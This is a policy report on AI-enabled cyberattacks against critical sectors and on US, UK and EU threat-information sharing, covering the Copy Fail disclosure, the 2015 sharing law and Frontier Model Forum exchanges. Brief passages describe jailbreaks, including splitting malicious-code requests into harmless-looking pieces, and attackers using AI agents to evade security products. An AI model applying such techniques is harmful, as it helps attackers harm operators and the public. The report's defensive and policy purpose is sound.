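# Sharing threat information and testing AI models for hacking ability to protect critical sectors

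## Why AI-enabled attacks put critical sectors under pressure

Critical sectors are industries whose failure would quickly endanger the public, such as water, electricity, health care, banking and telecommunications. The organisations that run these services, from national banks to village waterworks, are called operators. All operators depend on software, and software contains mistakes. A mistake that lets an outsider read, alter or stop something without permission is a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of attacking through a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. Until recently, both attackers and defenders were short of skilled people. Few could find a serious flaw in well-tested software, and fewer could turn one into a reliable exploit.

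Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have made hacking skill much easier to obtain. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, almost entirely without human steering. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. AI has also helped unskilled attackers. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The campaign needed no newly discovered flaw, because the attacker reportedly got in with stolen credentials on devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

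Most US measures to deal with AI-enabled attacks date from 2026. On 7 April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a federal clearinghouse to collect vulnerability reports, check and rank them, and pass them to those who can fix the flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to the law firm alert K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat data, expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) that banks and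 utilities want it extended to 2035.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw called Copy Fail went through every stage in the spring of 2026. It was in the kernel of Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The kernel is the central program that decides what each user may do. Anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could use Copy Fail to take complete control of it. Most versions of Linux released since 2017 had the flaw.

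The security company Theori found the flaw by combining human and AI work. According to Theori's page for its AI tool, Xint, the researcher Taeyang Lee started with the idea that one way of moving data inside the kernel might hide a neglected class of mistakes. Xint then searched all of the kernel's cryptography code in about an hour.

Theori reported the flaw privately to the Linux kernel security team on 23 March. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix exists or a deadline passes. The kernel's developers had a patch in place by 1 April. The flaw received a CVE number, its standard identifier in a shared catalogue, on 22 April. Theori published the flaw on 29 April, and within 24 hours a reliable exploit was on GitHub, a code-sharing site. These dates come from *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability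 (Copy Fail)*, a notice from UCLA's security office.

Real attacks using Copy Fail followed within days. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. However, Copy Fail works only from inside a machine, so an attacker first needs a stolen account or a second flaw to get in.

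Repair, the last stage, is the messiest. Most operators run Linux distributions, packaged versions that companies and volunteer groups assemble, rather than taking Linux straight from the kernel's developers. Each distribution has to adopt the kernel's fix, test it and ship it. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, a security firm's FAQ on the flaw, noted that some major distributions had not yet shipped updates, so CyberScoop's report that the major distributions had done so before Theori went public appears to be wrong. Three weeks after publication, Wilson (2026), in *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, had two people from Theori on a podcast to discuss why the exploit had come out before the distributions were ready. For a time, some operators faced a public exploit with no update to install. Even when an update exists, it protects operators only after they install it, which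 for a kernel usually means restarting the machine.

### Where AI speeds up each side

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Defenders have used it on a large scale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. But faster searching doesn't help both sides equally, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender's discovery does no good until the flaw has been reported and patched and the patch has been distributed and installed.

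AI can slow defenders down when they sort reports. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck told CyberScoop that hundreds of further exploits had appeared within five days of Copy Fail's publication, most of them AI-made copies of the original. Condon also complained that security teams had to spend time separating fact from exaggeration in Theori's announcement, which AI had helped to write. Theori replied that its staff had reviewed all of it for accuracy.

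Patches help attackers, because anyone who compares a program before and after a repair can often work out what was wrong with it. The fix for Copy Fail was in the kernel's public code for four weeks before Theori announced the flaw. AI models that read code well speed up both this analysis and the writing of an exploit. According to figures from Cisco, the network equipment maker, cited in FedTech's *Government Can Coordinate a New Vulnerability Response Model* (2026), the average time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers fell from about 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, and is now less than one day in many cases. Cisco sells security products, and its average can count only the minority of flaws that attackers did use, but the downward trend is hard to dispute.

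AI also helps both sides once an attack is under way. According to GAO's report, attackers have begun to use AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of tasks on their own, to run several stages of an attack with little human input. The report also describes defenders using AI to search network traffic and source code.

AI helps least with installing security fixes. A model may write a fix in minutes, but if a hospital cannot switch off a scanner until the weekend, the scanner stays vulnerable until then.

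### The resilience gap

The resilience gap is the difference between how fast attackers can exploit a flaw and how fast an operator can fix it, contain it or recover. It varies a great deal by sector, partly because some operators can patch much sooner than others. Suppose a large bank installs an urgent patch within three days, while a small water utility waits for its next planned shutdown, 90 days away. If attackers need 63 days to exploit the flaw, the bank finishes 60 days early and the utility 27 days late. If they need only one day, the bank is two days late and the utility is 89 days late.

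Both operators in this example are exposed to faster attackers, but the bank can get through two days by blocking suspicious traffic, putting more people on watch and restoring damaged systems from backups. Some banks can also look for their own flaws ahead of time. JPMorganChase, for example, was among the first companies to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. The utility may have nobody to start an emergency watch, and it cannot keep one up for 89 days.

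Many of the 152,000 public water systems in the United States lack adequate defences, according to experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, blames overworked staff, small budgets, a low tolerance for downtime and ageing equipment. More broadly, the World Economic Forum (2026) says that local authorities with small teams often have to defend essential services. An operator's size may matter as much as its sector. The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities together as operators that need help, and a community bank may have more in common with a local waterworks than with JPMorganChase.

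The equipment itself also delays patching. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. A common kind is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off. An office laptop can restart overnight, but a controller that maintains the pressure in a town's pipes may have no convenient time to stop. Some controllers are so old that their makers no longer issue patches for them.

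Operators can also narrow the gap by taking controllers off the internet, which shuts out many attackers at once, whether or not a patch exists. When hackers reached the internet-connected controllers of American water utilities in the summer of 2026 and changed the administrator passwords, staff isolated the affected systems and prevented major public health risks, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*.

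### What defenders share and what they measure

An operator can react sooner if it hears about an attack before it arrives. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, in a form that defenders can act on. It has several layers, which stay useful for very different lengths of time.

Indicators of compromise go out of date faster than other threat information. They are technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious address or a file's digital fingerprint. Security tools can search for thousands of them automatically, but an attacker can change an address in minutes. AI is likely to make indicators go out of date even sooner. GAO's report describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products, in order to refine ways of escaping detection.

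Attackers' methods change more slowly than the addresses they use. Before the summer's attacks on water utilities, CISA warned that hackers linked to Iran were targeting programmable logic controllers exposed to the internet (Tom's Hardware, *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert*). An operator could act on that warning without knowing any malicious addresses, but it had to know whether it had such a controller and where.

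Vulnerability information is a separate layer that covers which products have a flaw, whether a patch exists and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Short-staffed operators can use it to decide what to repair first. CISA's catalogue entry for Copy Fail is an example.

Strategic warnings concern what attackers may do over months or years. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, stayed inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility for nearly a year. The group wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would help it plan a later physical attack. A manager can use such a warning to argue for a bigger budget, but not to configure a firewall.

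Much of this material travels through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which firms in the same sector exchange threat information. Banks, water utilities and hospitals each have one. How much a member benefits depends on whether it has staff to read the bulletins and act on them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress on the June order, similarly says that the federal clearinghouse could strengthen operators' defences if the intelligence arrives in time and they can act on it.

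To judge how dangerous the next AI model will be, developers and governments use cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. In some tests, the model must write a working exploit for a single piece of software. In others, it attempts a whole attack, from entry to goal, on a simulated network called a cyber range. A developer may use the results to apply a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards are required. Under the June order, a classified set of tests is to determine which models count as covered frontier models, the government's designation for models with advanced cyber abilities. Their developers can then choose to give federal agencies early access. However, GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in either attack or defence.

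### Four views on what to do

Almost everyone in this debate wants better warnings and stronger operators, but they disagree about who should hold the information and what to prioritize when money and staff are short.

Those who want industry to run the channels for sharing threat information argue that companies have the relevant knowledge. AI developers can see how people misuse their models, and software companies write the patches. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes a coalition of private companies to help secure water systems, electric utilities and open-source software, ideally with a push from the executive branch and some funding from Congress.

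Supporters of a government-run system argue that no company has a duty to serve every operator and only the state can combine secret intelligence with reports from all sectors. The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as a way to cut duplicate scanning for flaws and give defenders a ranked list of what to fix. The Congressional Research Service warned that putting so much sensitive data in federal systems will attract attackers who want to steal it.

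A third camp cares less about who runs the channels than about getting the strongest models to defenders before attackers have anything comparable. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories asked for wider access to defensive models and threat intelligence, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Kertai and Castro, in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, propose that Congress provide $500 million in matching credits so that defenders can use frontier models to find and repair flaws in critical systems.

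The remaining view is that operators' basic security should come first. Hackers can get into a controller that is open to the internet without AI, and a utility that cannot install last year's patches will gain little from a list of new flaws. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Axios, 2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace says that AI adds speed and reach to attacks, but that these operators have struggled with exposed equipment and difficult patching for years. On this view, funding should go first to passwords, spare equipment and staff.

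## How companies and government share threat information today

The United States relies mainly on voluntary sharing. A company that spots an attack may warn its competitors, its sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) or the government, but the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't require it to. The law also doesn't require anyone who receives a warning to act on it. Separate rules require some operators to report incidents.

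Congress passed the law because companies had often kept quiet about threats. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 as an early example in *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). A sharing body for financial firms knew about the virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the responsible agencies. The virus went on to infect an estimated tenth of the world's internet-connected devices. Companies at the time worried that reporting to the government might expose trade secrets, attract antitrust investigators or lead shareholders to sue.

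### One warning, from a bank to a water utility

Suppose a bank's employees start receiving emails that link to a fake copy of the bank's login page. AI has written a different message for each person, and some mention the recipient's current project or a recent illness. One employee enters a password before the security team notices. The team blocks the page and decides to warn others.

The company first has to work out what to report. Older phishing campaigns often reused one subject line, which other companies' mail filters could search for. These emails may have no wording in common, so the useful facts are the sender's addresses, the address of the fake page and a description of how the attackers work.

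The bank then removes personal data. Phishing is one of the main examples in the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). A company can normally share the sender's address, the malicious link, any attachments and the text of the email, but it should usually delete the recipients' names and addresses. In this case the text contains private details, so the bank has to cut them or describe them generally, for instance as "emails that mention the recipient's health". Other companies therefore learn less about how the attackers chose and researched their targets. But if the attackers use the stolen password to send more phishing emails from the employee's account, the bank may share that employee's exact address, because outsiders could not otherwise tell the malicious emails from the bank's genuine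 ones.

Next the bank decides how far the warning may travel. Defenders around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | Only the recipient's own organisation |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know |
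| GREEN | The wider community of defenders, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The protocol has no legal force of its own, but the 2015 sharing law requires recipients to follow lawful restrictions set by the sender. If the embarrassed bank chooses AMBER when GREEN would do, its ISAC can warn other banks but must ask permission before telling the water sector. With GREEN, the ISAC could warn the water sector at once.

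The bank's software then encodes the warning in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security tools can read. A STIX record has separate fields for details such as the pattern to search for, the date from which it applies and the Traffic Light label. Records can also be linked, for example to connect the fake page's address to a description of the phishing method. A protocol called TAXII carries these records between computers. Together, STIX and TAXII let a company load a new malicious address into its defences without anybody retyping it. However, CISA's automated system accepts only a fixed set of fields, so an analyst who suspects that the attackers bought a stolen staff list may have to share that hunch by phone, or may not be able to share it at all.

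The bank sends the record to its ISAC and to CISA. The ISAC's analysts can compare it with reports from other members, add advice and send it on without the bank's name. CISA's channel is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that has run since 2016. It checks and cleans each record before passing it to all participants, and it withholds the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to release it. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report, but a recipient who doesn't know where a warning came from can't easily judge it or ask the sender about it.

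A small water utility is unlikely to have its own connection to AIS. If it hears about a phishing campaign against a bank at all, it will probably be through WaterISAC, its sector's ISAC, whose staff must first decide whether the campaign matters to waterworks. WaterISAC must also do its own check for personal data, because the law treats each organisation that forwards a warning as a new sharer. By the time the warning reaches the utility, the fake page's address may be out of date, but the utility can still use the description of the attackers' method. It can tell its employees that private details in an email don't prove it is genuine, and it can require a second login check.

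Starks (2026) reported in *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* that WaterISAC was also trying to reduce the delay in sharing threat information. Its executive director, Tom Dobbins, listed other problems that faster sharing won't solve, such as insecure connections through outside contractors.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law covers two kinds of information: cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify an attack or a weakness. It can describe a vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, a trick that gets a user to let an attacker in, the servers that control malicious software, or the harm an attack has done. A defensive measure detects, prevents or limits an attack, as a firewall rule does. Measures that damage other people's computers don't qualify, so the law doesn't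 authorize "hacking back".

The sender must be acting for a cybersecurity purpose, guard the information against unauthorised access and remove any personal data it knows is unrelated to the threat. If the bank copied the whole hard drive of a hacked laptop and sent it to CISA, the law probably would not cover the sharing, because most of the contents would not be threat indicators. The bank would need to extract the relevant parts first. Sharing that the law does not cover is not automatically illegal, but it lacks the law's protections.

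Protection from lawsuits is the best known of these. If someone sues a company over sharing that met the conditions, the court must promptly dismiss the case. This applies whenever companies share with one another or with an ISAC, and the bank would keep its protection even if the ISAC later mishandled the data. A company sharing with the government has immunity if it uses AIS, CISA's web form or an email to CISA, or if it tells its own federal regulator about a threat. It doesn't have this immunity if it goes first to the FBI, although the law's other protections still apply. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice point out that reporting a crime to investigators rarely creates a liability problem anyway.

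The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat data, but not prices, customer lists or business plans. Indicators shared with the government under the law are exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. Sharing an indicator with the government doesn't waive a company's legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, or its trade secret protection. Regulators can't use the indicator to punish the company, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

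The law gives immunity from lawsuits and an antitrust exemption only to "private entities", a term that includes a town's water or electricity service but not its police department.

Privacy was the main objection to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, but that objection has since weakened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law.

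### Does the law cover information about AI models?

Congress wrote the law with attacks on computer systems in mind, but AI developers also hold information about how people misuse their models and what the models can do. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) states the general rule that the law covers AI-related information only if it is a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The rule is correct, but companies still have to work out which information qualifies.

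Patterns of AI misuse should often qualify as threat indicators under the law. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The group's addresses and methods would look much like ordinary threat indicators. The law also covers suspicious communications that appear to be gathering technical information for an attack, which might include a series of questions to a chatbot about one utility's controllers. But just as a bank couldn't safely send a whole hard drive, a developer couldn't safely hand over all of a user's conversations and would have to pick out the relevant parts.

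Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions, are harder to classify. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A jailbreak that gets a bank's customer service model to reveal account records probably qualifies, but one that makes a chatbot write insults probably doesn't, since it threatens no computer system or data. The law also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms of use. Many jailbreaks fall between these cases. For example, one that gets a model to write malicious code may help someone attack another company's systems without harming the developer's own.

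Evaluation results fit the 2015 law worst, because its definitions cover attacks and weaknesses, while a report that a model completed an attack on a cyber range describes an ability. If the model found a real flaw in real software during the test, the developer could share the flaw under the law, but perhaps not the score. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists "capabilities of concern" separately from vulnerabilities and threats, but the law has no such category. Developers can still share test results under a contract or another law, but they can't count on the 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits or to keep the results out of public records.

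CNAS found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports the views of Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing legal definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add new ones. These would cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone questions a model systematically and trains a competing model on its answers.

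### Lapses and extensions

The law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods through spending bills, and has twice let it lapse. The dates below come from Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), CNAS's account of the second lapse, and, for the most recent extension, DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

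| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap that the House cleared on 1 September |

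On 8 December House leaders introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Senate was still negotiating a separate year-end package. Neither chamber had yet passed the new stopgap.

The first lapse gives some evidence of how much the law matters. A congressional staff member had predicted that expiry might cut threat information sharing by 80 or 90 percent. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, said sharing between industry and government was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). But the chief security officer of Health-ISAC saw companies become less willing to share with the government, and a software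 industry representative said lawyers were joining more of the discussions before companies shared. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concludes that the uncertainty slowed sharing but did not stop it.

That seems about right, although nobody appears to have measured the slowdown. Andersen had reason to reassure people, and industry had reason to want the law back. The lapse also lasted only six weeks, and companies could expect Congress to restore their protection soon, so a permanent expiry might do much more damage. But the prediction of an 80 or 90 percent fall now looks too high for a short lapse.

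### The fight over a ten-year renewal

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. They included the Chamber of Commerce and groups for aviation, telecommunications and technology companies. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the groups argued defenders had to share information faster to keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and would do so only if they were sure of their legal position. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a long renewal without other changes. The House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

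A long renewal term could also encourage new sharing systems. An ISAC or AI developer that wants to build one has to sign agreements, connect software and hire analysts, and it may hesitate if the legal basis could disappear in three months. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" among companies that already share, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new ones from starting. He favours a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI. CNAS's May paper argues for making the core of the law permanent and amending it when necessary, because ten years of expiry dates have not led to reform.

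Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal. He says he would support one if Congress adopted his amendment, which he describes as a way to "protect freedom of speech and prevent the government from trying to restrict speech". He says it would make it illegal, for example, for the government to send the FBI to the headquarters of Twitter or to Facebook and threaten the companies. He objects in particular to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

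Paul's opponents say that this has little to do with the sharing law. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency, which are both called CISA. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work had infringed free speech, and the Trump administration says it has cracked down on that work. Paul could answer that the next president might change agency policy, while a statute would bind later administrations too. That is a fair reason to want a statute. But his amendment concerns pressure on social media companies, which is not an issue when a bank reports a phishing page, so Congress could decide on the amendment and the sharing law separately.

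The dispute may ease in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair. Matishak reported that Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to succeed him. She co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the law unchanged until 2035.

### The government's side of the system

Even with the law in force, the number of AIS participants fell 65 percent, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Only 87 of the 105 were outside the federal government. Some of those are ISACs, which can pass warnings on to many members, so AIS reaches more organisations than participate directly. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant.

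The number of indicators has fluctuated much more sharply. It fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to about 800,000 in 2022, mainly because one federal participant stopped sharing. It rose from about one million in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024, mainly because a single security platform joined. That platform supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Its indicators have varied origins because it gathers data from many customers, but AIS could lose most of its supply again if that one company left.

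None of these totals measures how many attacks the indicators stopped. The inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but people who value a service may be more likely to answer questions about it. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

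Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is one of many federal channels. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) found 14 agencies using 11 methods to share threat information with operators. CISA and the FBI dealt with all 16 critical sectors, while the other 12 agencies dealt with their own sectors. At least a third of the agencies and outside organisations GAO consulted mentioned each of six challenges, including limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. One outside organisation said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was first known.

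GAO asked CISA to assess whether this mix of methods made sense and whether to retire any of them. By September 2025, CISA had shown GAO that it was holding monthly classified briefings and extra unclassified ones, but it had not shown that it had compared them with existing methods or decided which channels operators could safely ignore.

CISA has also had fewer people to do this work since losing roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Daniel says the agency now issues fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds details such as severity scores to only some public vulnerability records. He blames cuts in staff and money for both changes. A vulnerability record without a severity score is much less helpful to a small operator deciding what to fix first.

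Some of the bodies that connected CISA to operators have lost federal support too. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and companies discuss weaknesses without open meetings. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The centre began to charge for membership, so a small town could now have to pay for warnings it had received free. Industry-run ISACs, such as those for banks and water utilities, continued.

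CISA has begun to rebuild. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the agency had set a year-long schedule for reviewing its services. In November its acting head told senior staff to consider a new set of priorities, including partnerships, in every decision, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). In December a White House memo urged regulators to encourage companies to share more information, because the government feared it did not know enough about growing threats, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). It is too early to tell whether these plans and instructions will give operators faster or better warnings.

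### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom gives a larger role to one body, the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the people who advise companies work in the same organisation as those who collect secret intelligence. A water company, for example, can register its internet addresses and domain names with the centre's free Early Warning service, which tells it about signs of an attack or a weakness on its network. These alerts suit a small operator better than a long list of indicators that mostly concern other organisations' systems. However, Early Warning can only report what the centre's sources detect, so it doesn't replace exchanges between companies.

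The European Union leaves most of the work to its member states. Its main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, requires them to ensure that companies in important sectors can voluntarily exchange threat information, including technical indicators, attackers' methods and near misses. Each country has at least one national response team, and the teams share information through an EU network. European companies must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation, which accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data but limits the processing to what is strictly necessary. The American law is less strict about personal data, since a company must remove only the irrelevant data that it knows is there.

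Companies can lose some legal protection when they send warnings abroad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects an American bank that warns a private company in Europe, but not one that warns a foreign government. The bank may still alert Britain's National Cyber Security Centre if other laws allow it, but without the immunity it would have if it sent the same warning to CISA.

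## The case for channels run by AI developers and industry

When an attacker uses a commercial AI model to write malicious code, the model's developer may notice before any victim does, because the attacker's requests pass through its servers. Security companies likewise see attacks on their customers. Supporters of industry-run channels therefore argue that AI developers and security companies should warn one another directly, without waiting for a government agency to collect and redistribute what they know. But if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, the developer sees none of the requests.

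Supporters also say that industry moves faster. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counted at least five industry projects to repair open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies had announced four of the five before the White House presented Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse, in mid-July. An announcement doesn't prove that a project is up and running, but at least one of the five, Athena, already had patches when it launched.

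Companies may also be more candid with their peers than with a regulator. An engineer who finds an embarrassing hole in a model's safeguards can tell a counterpart at a rival company, who may well have the same problem, without risking a fine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, similarly warned, about Gold Eagle, that companies will hesitate to hand over information if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust trouble (FDD, 2026). Rival developers do talk to each other. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson,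 *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers have a formal channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. All of its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026 testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

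The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members might, for example, share the addresses a group used when it tried to steal a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Under this last category, developers can discuss the test results that fit poorly under the 2015 sharing law.

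Two of the three categories concern the safety of models more than that of operators. A phishing campaign against hospitals would fit clearly only if the attackers had jailbroken or otherwise manipulated a model to write the emails. Even then, the hospitals would not hear about it through the Forum, because the agreement restricts sharing to members.

Members may use the information they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, if Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI may use that information to test its own models, repair their safeguards or train its monitoring systems to spot similar attempts. It may not use the information to improve its products in general. The Forum says it has also built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

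Much less is public about what has passed through the channel. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of a non-profit's review of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve either a legitimate user or an attacker. But the update doesn't specify how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them, or which companies contributed most. The May brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without naming one. Companies evidently use the channel, but outsiders can't tell how often.

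The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's brief distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. The first is information sharing. For example, a developer might discover that users can get malicious code from its model by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces, and describe the trick to other developers so they can check their own models. This sharing is voluntary and ongoing, and every participant both gives and receives information.

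Now suppose someone uses the trick to shut down a hospital's computers, and a law requires developers to tell a particular authority about such events. The developer's formal notice is incident reporting, which sends information one way, after a defined event and usually within a deadline. Meanwhile, the developer's staff close the attacker's accounts, repair the safeguard and work with the people affected. This work is incident response, and the developer should have rehearsed it.

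The brief mainly warns that a badly written reporting law could discourage sharing. If telling a rival about a near miss created a legal duty to report it, the developer's lawyers might advise saying nothing. The brief also notes that a government office may receive reports but have no one who can act on them. Both warnings are sensible, but the Forum's members also have an interest in a narrow definition of "incident", because anything outside it stays in a voluntary channel, where companies decide what to share. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

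### Developers' public threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that share some of what they learn about people who have misused their models. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute review lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, at intervals of one to four months. OpenAI's reports describe operations it had stopped and tactics such as phishing, writing malicious software and spreading political propaganda. The Forum has arranged briefings on these reports for researchers at other member companies.

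A report is much more useful to defenders if it contains indicators of compromise that a security tool can load. Google's threat analysts have sometimes published lists of them, such as addresses and file fingerprints. Anthropic described the attackers' methods at length in its November 2025 account of a Chinese espionage campaign but did not include such a list. Developers may not always have many indicators to share, because a chatbot log shows what a user asked for but not necessarily which servers they later attacked from.

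A large bank can still use a report without indicators, because its analysts can read about a method and write a rule to detect it. A small water utility probably has nobody to do that, so the public reports help it most when a security company or an ISAC turns them into something it can use.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

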